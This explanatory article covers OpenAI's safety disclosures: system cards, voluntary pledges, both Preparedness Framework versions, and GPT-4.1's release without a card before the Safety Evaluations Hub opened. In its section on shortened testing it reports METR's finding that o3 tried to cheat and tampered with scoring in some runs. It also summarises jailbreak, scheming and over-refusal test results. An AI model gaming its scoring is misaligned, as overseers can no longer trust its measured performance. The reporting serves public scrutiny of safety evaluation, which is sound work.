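# OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub and its safety disclosure after GPT-4.1

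## System cards and what OpenAI had promised to publish before April 2025

The Safety Evaluations Hub is a web page where OpenAI publishes safety test scores for many of its AI models. OpenAI opened it on 14 May 2025, a month after releasing a language model called GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually came with its models. OpenAI said it left out the report because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the limit of current capability. Critics objected, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 and whether a page of scores can replace one.

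Both parts depend on what a system card was and what OpenAI had said it would publish. By April 2025, OpenAI had said a good deal about this in several places, with different wording each time.

### What a system card contains

A system card is a report in which OpenAI describes a model or product's safety tests, their results, the risks found and the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, dated 27 February 2025, was the last full card before GPT-4.1 and is a fair example.

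It opens with a short account of training, in which OpenAI described its methods in general terms and named the kinds of data it had used (public material, partner data and in-house datasets) but not the amounts.

The next tests cover what the model will write. OpenAI sent GPT-4.5 requests for forbidden content and had an autograder, a program that scores another model's answers, judge the replies. The main measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 on the standard set of requests and 0.85 on a harder one. On a second measure, which tracks excessive caution, it complied with only 71% of harmless requests that touch on dangerous subjects, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to produce content it is trained to refuse. GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 against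 jailbreaks written by human testers. On StrongReject, an academic test built from known jailbreak techniques, it scored 0.34 when OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of techniques for each prompt, compared with 0.87 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Further tables cover invented facts about people, social bias, and whether the model follows a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them.

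Red teaming means attacking a model to find out where it fails. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused prompts from the red teaming of two earlier systems and ran no new round with human attackers. Its stated reason was that models still failed many of the old prompts. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to 51% of one set and 46% of the other. The 0.99 from the standard test, seen alone, would give a very different idea of how the model holds up against a determined user.

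Two outside groups assessed GPT-4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working toward a goal against the wishes of the people in charge), rated the risk from GPT-4.5 below that from o1. METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own, had seven days with an earlier version and estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. Alongside METR's results, OpenAI included a caveat that tests on a finished model allow outsiders to give only limited assurances about safety.

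The longest part of the card covers severe risks, which OpenAI tested for under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for evaluating such risks and deciding on safeguards. In hacking exercises, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school problems, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones, with twelve attempts at each. On questions about making biological weapons, a version without the final safeguards scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage of the process. The safeguarded version refused and scored 0% at every stage. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, rated the model medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy.

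OpenAI also wrote in that part of the card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", though it still published a full card for it. It reasoned that GPT-4.5 was its largest language model but added no new frontier capabilities and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the severe-risk tests.

A system card like this has three uses. It informs users and developers, who could learn from the GPT-4.5 card that the model is about as vulnerable to known jailbreaks as its predecessor, GPT-4o. It also lets outsiders check some of the results, because StrongReject and several of the other tests are public. A researcher with access to the model can rerun those, but not the tests that rely on OpenAI's internal test sets. Finally, the risk ratings are evidence that OpenAI followed its own policy, which at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated medium or lower after safeguards.

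A disclosure can do one of these jobs without doing another. A system card published three months late is still useful to developers from then on, but nobody outside the company could have used it to question the launch. A table of refusal scores gives users some information but doesn't show whether the company ran its severe-risk tests.

### The written promises

The oldest promise dates from July 2023, when OpenAI and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments that the Biden administration published. The sixth item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits the companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". These reports should cover roughly what a system card does: the safety evaluations conducted (including those for dangerous capabilities, where disclosure is responsible), significant limitations,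 effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

The words "within scope" are important because a commitment that refers to particular models covers only generative ones that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House said this meant, for example, models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

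If "current" means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level that summer, and nearly every serious new language model from OpenAI would exceed it by 2025. If it means the day each model is released, a report is due only when the model outperforms everything else on the market. A company could then release a series of strong models, each slightly behind the best, without having to report on any of them. The second reading is probably more natural, since a frontier fixed in 2023 soon stops being a frontier, but the list of named models gives the first some support.

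Readers quickly noticed how narrow the commitments were. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien called the explicit focus on frontier models notable. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that the commitments excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4. The commitments also don't define "overall" or "significant", so it is unclear whether they cover a model that leads at one kind of work and trails at the rest. The sixth item sets no deadline for the report. The preamble describes a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, and it includes publishing the test results in that duty. This suggests a report at launch or earlier without quite requiring one.

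At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations, again including OpenAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Like the White House pledge, these commitments cover only frontier AI, but they define it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They therefore cover a model that equals the best without beating it, which the White House pledge does not.

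The duty to publish is vaguer. The signatories affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They did not explicitly promise a report for each release. In a separate item, they promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage risk, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The only document with a due date was a general safety framework, which each company had to publish by the next summit, in France.

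Between those two pledges, OpenAI made a promise of its own in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023. The framework set up four categories of severe risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each would be rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI wrote that it would "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" rating the model in every category, both before and after safeguards. The scorecard was one of the framework's three sections and came with a sample table, so readers could expect to see it filled in.

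This is the most concrete of the three promises, but it may not cover every new model. The scorecard was supposed to track "our current pre-mitigation model risk", which sounds like the level the company as a whole had reached. If so, a new model weaker than OpenAI's best would not change the scorecard. The framework mentions system cards only in passing, in a list of safety processes OpenAI already had, and OpenAI did not promise there to keep publishing them.

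### What OpenAI did in practice

At first, OpenAI described its practice in broader terms than any of these pledges. In an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it wrote that it published a system card "for new AI systems that we deploy" (OpenAI, 2023). It had produced two cards before the White House commitments, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It then published cards for DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's ability to read images, both before ChatGPT users had access to those systems.

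OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024 without a system card or scorecard. It stated only that the model did not score above medium in any risk category. In late July, OpenAI added a short "Risk Scorecard" paragraph to the launch page. The paragraph gave a single overall rating of medium, both before and after safeguards.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who then ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, objected in early August that this was not what OpenAI had promised. The framework called for a rating in each category, and OpenAI had given one rating for all of them. It had also published nothing about how it had tested the model. He was bothered most that OpenAI took credit for carrying out its framework without admitting what it had left out. He thought it would probably have been fine if the company had said it was behind schedule and explained its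 plan.

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) five days later, on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch. The card included the missing ratings, which were low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. OpenAI wrote that it was sharing the card in line with its commitments to the White House. The delay is partly defensible because the card concentrates on spoken conversation, a feature that OpenAI was still offering only to a limited group. But the text version had been public since May, and some of the testing was also late. External red teamers worked on successive versions until late June, and METR and Apollo Research did their evaluations after the text version was out.

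In his post *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Stein-Perlman thanked OpenAI for publishing and called the outside evaluations better than nothing, though he would have much preferred them before deployment. A reader replying to him found no sign in the card that OpenAI had run its severe-risk tests on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, although OpenAI had said in the framework that it would test versions trained for the particular misuse in question to see the worst case.

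After this, OpenAI published the scorecard ratings inside each new system card, as it did for GPT-4.5, rather than in the form the framework described. This is easy to follow and arguably better than a single running table, since the ratings appear next to the evidence. However, a model released without a system card also has no published scorecard.

The second late card was for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. It ran on an early version of o3, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. A day later, the company added a note to its *Introducing deep research* (2025) saying that it had tested the underlying model, rated it medium risk, and would publish a system card when it widened access to the cheaper Plus plan.

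In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), a long review of the feature, Zvi Mowshowitz called the missing card "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who agreed that staged releases have value but denied that this means "anything goes" as long as the price is $200 a month. Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI for its position. By his account, the company always tested before even a limited release, but believed it had to share safety information only once a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers using its API. He objected that anyone willing to pay could get Pro, so the release was not very limited with respect to the worst risks.

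OpenAI kept the promise it had made in the note. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the day Plus users got access and 23 days after the launch. The card repeated that the main safety tests had come before the Pro launch, and added that OpenAI had since done more human probing and automated testing. OpenAI rated the model medium in all four categories. This lapse was milder than GPT-4o's because the wait was shorter, the first audience was smaller, and OpenAI had announced its plan almost at once. The account OpenAI gave Mowshowitz has more lasting importance, because it included API releases among those that call for disclosure, and GPT-4.1 was released through the API ten weeks later.

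By February 2025, OpenAI had narrowed its description of when it publishes system cards. On 7 February, it wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". The 2023 sentence had not included the word "frontier". OpenAI listed six cards published since the White House pledge, covering DALL-E 3, GPT-4's vision, GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The description was narrower still in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD posted on 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out. There OpenAI wrote that it "typically" releases cards for significant launches that "advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks".

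The same report lists all the documents, which are eleven system cards and one addendum (a shorter document that extends an earlier card to a new version of the model). The list doesn't include GPT-4 Turbo, although OpenAI sold that model to developers before GPT-4o and compared GPT-4o against it in GPT-4o's card. OpenAI had therefore not published a card for every model. It had also published some cards that its pledges didn't require, including cards for products like Operator and for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI itself said was not a frontier model.

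### The position on 13 April 2025

The day before GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI had committed in writing to report publicly on significant new models more powerful than the industry frontier. It had also made a looser commitment in Seoul that covered models matching the frontier. Finally, it had committed in writing to keep its severe-risk ratings up to date, under a framework that it would replace two days later. Whether a model fell under any of these commitments depended on how one read "current", "overall" and "match".

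OpenAI had published system cards for most of its prominent releases over two years, and in 2023 it said that it did this for the new systems it deployed. Customers and researchers therefore had good reason to expect a card with the next model, although OpenAI had nowhere promised one for every model or on the day of launch.

None of these promises had the force of law, and no law in force in April 2025 required OpenAI to publish a system card. The White House called its commitments voluntary and presented them as a stopgap until regulation on the same issues came into force.

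## April 2025: GPT-4.1 is released without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 in three sizes: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. It offered them only through its API, the paid service developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The models were not available in ChatGPT, but OpenAI said it had been adding many of the same improvements to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o.

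The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, is mostly about coding, following instructions and handling long inputs. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported problems in real software projects, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of tasks and GPT-4o 33.2%. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions would not run on its machines. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. The new models could take in a million tokens (word fragments), compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4.1 set a record on questions about long videos, scoring 72.0% to GPT-4o's 65.3%. A typical query cost 26% less on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI said matched or beat GPT-4o on tests of intelligence, cost 83% less than GPT-4o.

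OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 only with its own earlier models. Some of those results matter for the dispute that followed:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Aider polyglot, "diff" format (coding exercises) | 52.9% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 38.3% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
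| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| OpenAI-MRCR, two needles (finding passages in 128,000 tokens) | 57.2% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 22.1% | 18.7% |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every test in the published tables except one on calling software functions, where it scored one point lower. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far ahead of GPT-4.1 in mathematics and clearly ahead in science, but GPT-4.1 was better than both at repairing software and finding things in long documents.

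OpenAI also announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks for much less money. GPT-4.5 had a full system card, so developers who switched to GPT-4.1 would be moving from a model with published safety results to one without any.

The launch post has prices, benchmark tables, reports from six customers and a long list of contributors, but nothing on safety testing. OpenAI gave no refusal scores, jailbreak results or risk ratings, and it didn't say whether it had run any safety tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, also without a system card, it included a one-line statement about the model's risk level.

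Members of the public had already been using GPT-4.1 for two weeks when it launched. It was available as an anonymous model called Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Simon Willison (2025) noted on his weblog that an OpenAI researcher accidentally revealed the codename during the launch broadcast, and OpenRouter confirmed the connection.

### The company's argument

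OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported a fuller answer later in April. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed the reporter to the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, and to a 2023 OpenAI post containing the White House pledge's phrase about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CyberScoop presented the phrase as a rule about where OpenAI puts its testing effort. In the White House text, it limits which models the promises cover, including the promise to publish reports.

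Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the most developed version of this argument in a series of posts on 14 May. That day, OpenAI was also adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and opening the Safety Evaluations Hub. Heidecke said OpenAI had run its safety tests before the API launch in April and that GPT-4.1 had done about as well on them as GPT-4o. In the third post, which Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* reproduced, he said GPT-4.1 was a notable improvement but had no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound or images) or "ways of interacting" and was no more intelligent than o3. He concluded that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models."

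OpenAI's public argument for leaving out the system card relied on a comparison with o3, which it released on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. On GPT-4.1's launch day, nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was the weaker model. This doesn't make the comparison wrong. Heidecke was writing in May, when both models were public, and OpenAI had had o3 for months (an early version already ran deep research).

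The fact that GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3 is more relevant to some parts of a system card than to others. It is quite good evidence that GPT-4.1 doesn't pose severe risks. In the card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, dated 16 April, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found neither model capable enough to count as high risk for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement. If o3 can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, a less capable model very probably can't either.

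A developer can't infer from a model's rank in intelligence how often it will make things up or ignore instructions. In the same card, o4-mini invented facts at a rate of 48% on a test of questions about people, compared with 33% for the more capable o3. But o3's rate was about twice that of the older o1, which was 16%. When a developer's instructions conflicted with higher-priority ones, o3 obeyed the right set 86% of the time and o4-mini only 68%. These rates have to be measured for each model, and OpenAI published them for o4-mini even though it, like GPT-4.1, doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence.

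Heidecke's description of the safety considerations for GPT-4.1 as "substantial" is also an argument against omitting the system card. If they were substantial but different, the natural response would have been to publish a different and perhaps shorter document.

### Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model

"Frontier" has at least five possible meanings here, and OpenAI did not choose one in April.

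If "frontier" means the best in the industry, OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Its best-known result was 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* pointed out that OpenAI had left out Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly reached 70%. On MultiChallenge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 51.9 against GPT-4.1's 38.3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* (2025). GPT-4.1 did set a record on long videos, but that doesn't make it the best model overall.

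OpenAI was also right that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, though less clearly, if the word means the best model at OpenAI. At its release on 14 April, GPT-4.1 beat the company's earlier models at repairing software and searching long inputs but trailed them at mathematics and science. OpenAI marketed it as "a leading model for coding", and the headline of Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1* quoted a description of it as the company's "smartest model for complex tasks". The release of o3 two days later mostly settled the question in OpenAI's favor. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed records for o3 on several tests that GPT-4.1 had also taken, including MultiChallenge and two that involve images. GPT-4.1 kept an advantage on long inputs, because o3 could take in only 200,000 tokens, a fifth of GPT-4.1's limit.

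A third meaning is a model that opens up new kinds of use. This is the closest to Heidecke's point about modalities, and he was right that GPT-4.1 added none, since it takes text and images and returns text, as GPT-4o already did. His claim about "ways of interacting" is harder to judge. The jump to a million tokens lets a developer submit an entire codebase or a long stack of contracts at once, and OpenAI advertised the models as "considerably more effective at powering agents", meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user on their own. People were already building agents on GPT-4o, so this is arguably an extension of existing uses. It is still odd that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 for the new things developers could build with it but excused it from a safety report on the grounds that it allowed nothing new.

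Some laws and policies use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide which models count as frontier. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply that test to GPT-4.1, because the company has not disclosed the model's size or training methods. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "large, compute-intensive" and sold GPT-4.1 as the cheaper replacement, which suggests that GPT-4.1 is smaller, but the price of running a model is only weak evidence of how much compute its training took. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued from o3's price and knowledge cutoff that o3 was probably GPT-4.1 with reasoning added. This is a guess, but if it is right, GPT-4.1 was the foundation of OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI's own use of "frontier" doesn't fit a compute test, since the company wrote that GPT-4.5, its largest model, was not frontier.

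Finally, "frontier" could be read as OpenAI used it in its earlier promises, in which case whether GPT-4.1 counts depends on the promise. The White House pledge almost certainly covers GPT-4.1 if "current industry frontier" means the frontier of July 2023, but not if it means the frontier on release day, as OpenAI's spokesperson evidently assumed. The Seoul commitments cover models that match the most advanced ones. GPT-4.1 did so on some tasks but not in general, so it is reasonable to leave it out.

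OpenAI's own descriptions of its practice are less favourable to the company. Its 2023 statement about publishing system cards for new systems was not limited to frontier models, and GPT-4.1 was plainly a new system. The account OpenAI gave Mowshowitz in February 2025 had no such limit either. It treated an API release as enough to call for safety information, and GPT-4.1 was available in the API from its first day.

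OpenAI's use of the word "frontier" elsewhere that spring further weakens its argument. In February it had published a full system card for GPT-4.5, while writing that the model was not a frontier model and that tests had found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. Both points also applied to GPT-4.1. On 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to keep publishing severe-risk findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. OpenAI was therefore counting GPT-4.5 as a frontier release two months after writing that it was not a frontier model.

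OpenAI could reply that the frontier had advanced since May 2024, when GPT-4o was at or near it, so a model could beat GPT-4o a year later without being a frontier model. That argument works for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.5, which was only six weeks old and which GPT-4.1 was replacing in the API. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model was reasonable and, on most readings, true. But OpenAI now treated this as a reason not to publish a system card, which it had not done before.

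### What version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 was released. CyberScoop mistakenly called GPT-4.1 the first model released since the change, but OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini describes that launch as the first under version 2. The spokesperson who cited version 2 was therefore defending the release with a rule that did not yet apply to it. Still, version 2 is the most detailed account of which models OpenAI thinks it has to test for severe risks and what it will publish about them.

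The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could lead to such harm. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI won't deploy it without strong safeguards. A model at Critical opens a new route and needs safeguards even during development.

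A deployment falls under the framework if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and OpenAI's existing safeguards reports don't already deal with the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data)
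- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained on a larger one's outputs) whose capabilities rise unexpectedly far

A footnote adds that a model OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold normally needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have risen significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

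Under these rules, OpenAI has a good case for leaving GPT-4.1 out. None of its models had reached High by then, and the company would soon report that even o3 had not. Only the fourth example comes close to applying. A 21-point rise on a software test is large, and software skill is somewhat relevant to both hacking and self-improvement. But GPT-4.1 was still weaker than o3 in general, and the example applies only if the rise surprised OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish any decision by the Safety Advisory Group about GPT-4.1.

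In the section on publication, OpenAI uses a different test and commits to releasing information about its results "for major deployments". This includes what it tested, the capability results in each tracked category, and its reasons for deploying. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this, for instance to protect intellectual property.

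OpenAI doesn't define "major". Releasing three models to every developer, one of them a replacement for GPT-4.5, would be a major deployment in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI promises to publish only results under the framework, and if GPT-4.1 wasn't covered, there may have been none. The post announcing version 2 uses a third phrase, "each frontier model release". To predict whether OpenAI will publish findings for its next model, a reader has to work out whether the model is covered, major and frontier, all of which OpenAI ultimately decides.

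This policy does not require a system card even for a model that meets every test. The framework does not cover refusal rates, jailbreak scores, invented facts or social bias, which make up much of a typical card.

Version 2 also changed how OpenAI reports severe-risk findings. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, saying they had played no practical part in its work. The GPT-4.5 card had included a rating for each category. The o3 card gives individual test results but otherwise shows only that the model is below High in each category. OpenAI also renamed the Scorecard, which it had promised in 2023 to update frequently, the Capabilities Report. Staff write this report for the Safety Advisory Group, and Version 2 contains no promise of a regularly updated public table.

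Version 2 of the framework no longer rates models for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says in the framework that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. This approach is coherent, but it means that a successor to GPT-4o wouldn't be rated for what had been GPT-4o's highest-rated risk.

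In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-4o's missing scorecard, called version 2 clearly better than the first. He thought OpenAI had structured it more sensibly and taken more notice of the danger from misaligned models inside the company. He also found it underspecified. In the sections on safeguards, OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, so in his view the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

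### The tests of fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that version 2 of the framework had dropped the commitment to test task-specific versions of OpenAI's models. These are copies that the company deliberately trains to be good at something dangerous, such as designing a new biological weapon, to find out how bad the worst case could be. Before version 2 came out, Adler had argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate the risk without such tests. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to them, but found only limited evidence that it was doing them.

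In version 2, OpenAI narrowed this commitment. Its testers will use a model's strongest settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps). Version 2 mentions fine-tuning as a test method only as an example of something to do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI did not release GPT-4.1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

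There is a reasonable case for the change. Someone with a model's weights can retrain it at will, while someone using it through an API can do only what the company allows. The worst case is therefore different, and testing for it is expensive. The framework also lists letting customers fine-tune a model among the changes that can require a new assessment. One commenter on Adler's post argued that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at launch, because better scaffolds come later. Adler agreed about scaffolds but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test even those. Another commenter, who had worked on early tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022, recalled warning then that such tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them, and said colleagues had assured him that it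 would.

Adler's main complaint about version 2 was that OpenAI had not been candid about the change. He wrote on X, in a post CyberScoop quoted, that people could disagree about whether these tests were needed, and that dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. But he wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". The framework's change log supports his complaint. The entry on testing methods describes the new text as giving "more detail", and OpenAI did not state in any of the log's twelve entries that it had narrowed the commitment to fine-tune models for testing.

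The objection applies to GPT-4.1 only indirectly, because a less capable model is less worrying even after hostile training. GPT-4o's system card shows no sign of such a test, and a card for GPT-4.1 might not have either, but publishing one would have let people check.

### What the missing card meant to critics

Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-4.1 within days of its release and reported, under the heading "Safety Third", that he had found no mention by OpenAI of any safety concern. He saw "very little marginal risk" in the model, given what was already on the market, and thought the company's testers were probably busy with o3 and o4-mini.

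He had two worries about that conclusion. The first was that a faster, cheaper model can in effect create a new risk, because misuse that was once too expensive may become worthwhile. The second was that outsiders could only assume OpenAI had successfully applied its usual safeguards to GPT-4.1. The first worry applies somewhat to GPT-4.1 mini, which did much of GPT-4o's work at a sixth of the price, but a fraudster in April 2025 could choose from many other cheap models. The second is the better objection because developers need to know whether a model's safeguards work even if the model isn't unusually capable.

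Mowshowitz disliked the precedent most. He would have settled for one sentence saying that OpenAI had run its safety tests, that GPT-4.1 had done well and that it added no risk. Heidecke's posts a month later came close to providing it. They suggest, in OpenAI's favor, that it had tested the model and just hadn't published the results. They also make its silence in April harder to explain, because by Heidecke's account OpenAI already had the results and could easily have added the sentence to the launch post.

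Google had also been slow to publish documentation, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its model card only weeks later. OpenAI, however, maintained that GPT-4.1 did not require a system card at all.

Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction between frontier and other models "makes sense from a consistency standpoint". He thought it made less sense given how OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o throughout and presented it as a kind of successor, so he expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, and thought OpenAI should have foreseen this when it decided what to publish.

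OpenAI could correctly reply that its framework is about severe risk, which is different from wide use, but Jurinčić raised a broader question. A business replacing GPT-4o in a customer-service tool has little interest in whether the new model could help build a weapon. It wants to know whether its existing safeguards will still work, and the GPT-4o card doesn't include that information. GPT-4.1 was also more than a stopgap. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company kept it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026 and did not change its API availability at that time.

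### The report on shortened testing

Many people read the news about GPT-4.1 in light of a Financial Times report from 11 April, three days before the launch, that OpenAI was cutting the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the comparison that drew the most attention, that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

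The report also contained two specific complaints. The first, which matched what Adler had found, was that OpenAI had fine-tuned special versions for its misuse tests only for older, less capable models, and had given no such results for o1 or o3-mini. The second was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then developed further. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice because the company might release a different model from the one it had tested.

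OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Heidecke said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. On fine-tuning, OpenAI said there was no standard requirement, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Four days later, in version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and so needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional slower expert studies to check that those tests were measuring the right things.

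The o3 card allows a partial check. METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, far less than six months but about twice the seven days it had with GPT-4.5. It evaluated earlier checkpoints, a practice the Financial Times's sources had complained about, although OpenAI wrote that it also gave its outside assessors the final candidates. METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. In one exercise, which involved making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

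Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, said in response to the report that AI companies "seem to be cutting more and more corners on safety". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* connected the report with the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work and said when he left that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products.

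The Financial Times's story was about o3, so it is not evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4.1. A smaller step up in capability might also justify a shorter round of tests. But a system card is where OpenAI usually states which version it tested and which outside groups had access. Readers could compare the accusation about o3 with that model's card five days later, but OpenAI had published nothing that would let them do the same for GPT-4.1.

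## May 2025: the Safety Evaluations Hub and GPT-4.1's scores on it

On 14 May 2025, thirty days after releasing GPT-4.1 to developers, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and opened the Safety Evaluations Hub. The hub contained the first safety scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4.1, and the company directed people there for the model's results.

Neowin (2025) reported that ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could pick GPT-4.1 from the model menu that day, and that Enterprise and Edu customers would get it in the following weeks. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all paying users, and free users got it once they had used up their GPT-4o allowance. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) gave ChatGPT's context limits as 128,000 tokens for Pro users, 32,000 for Plus and 8,000 for free users, compared with a million in the API.

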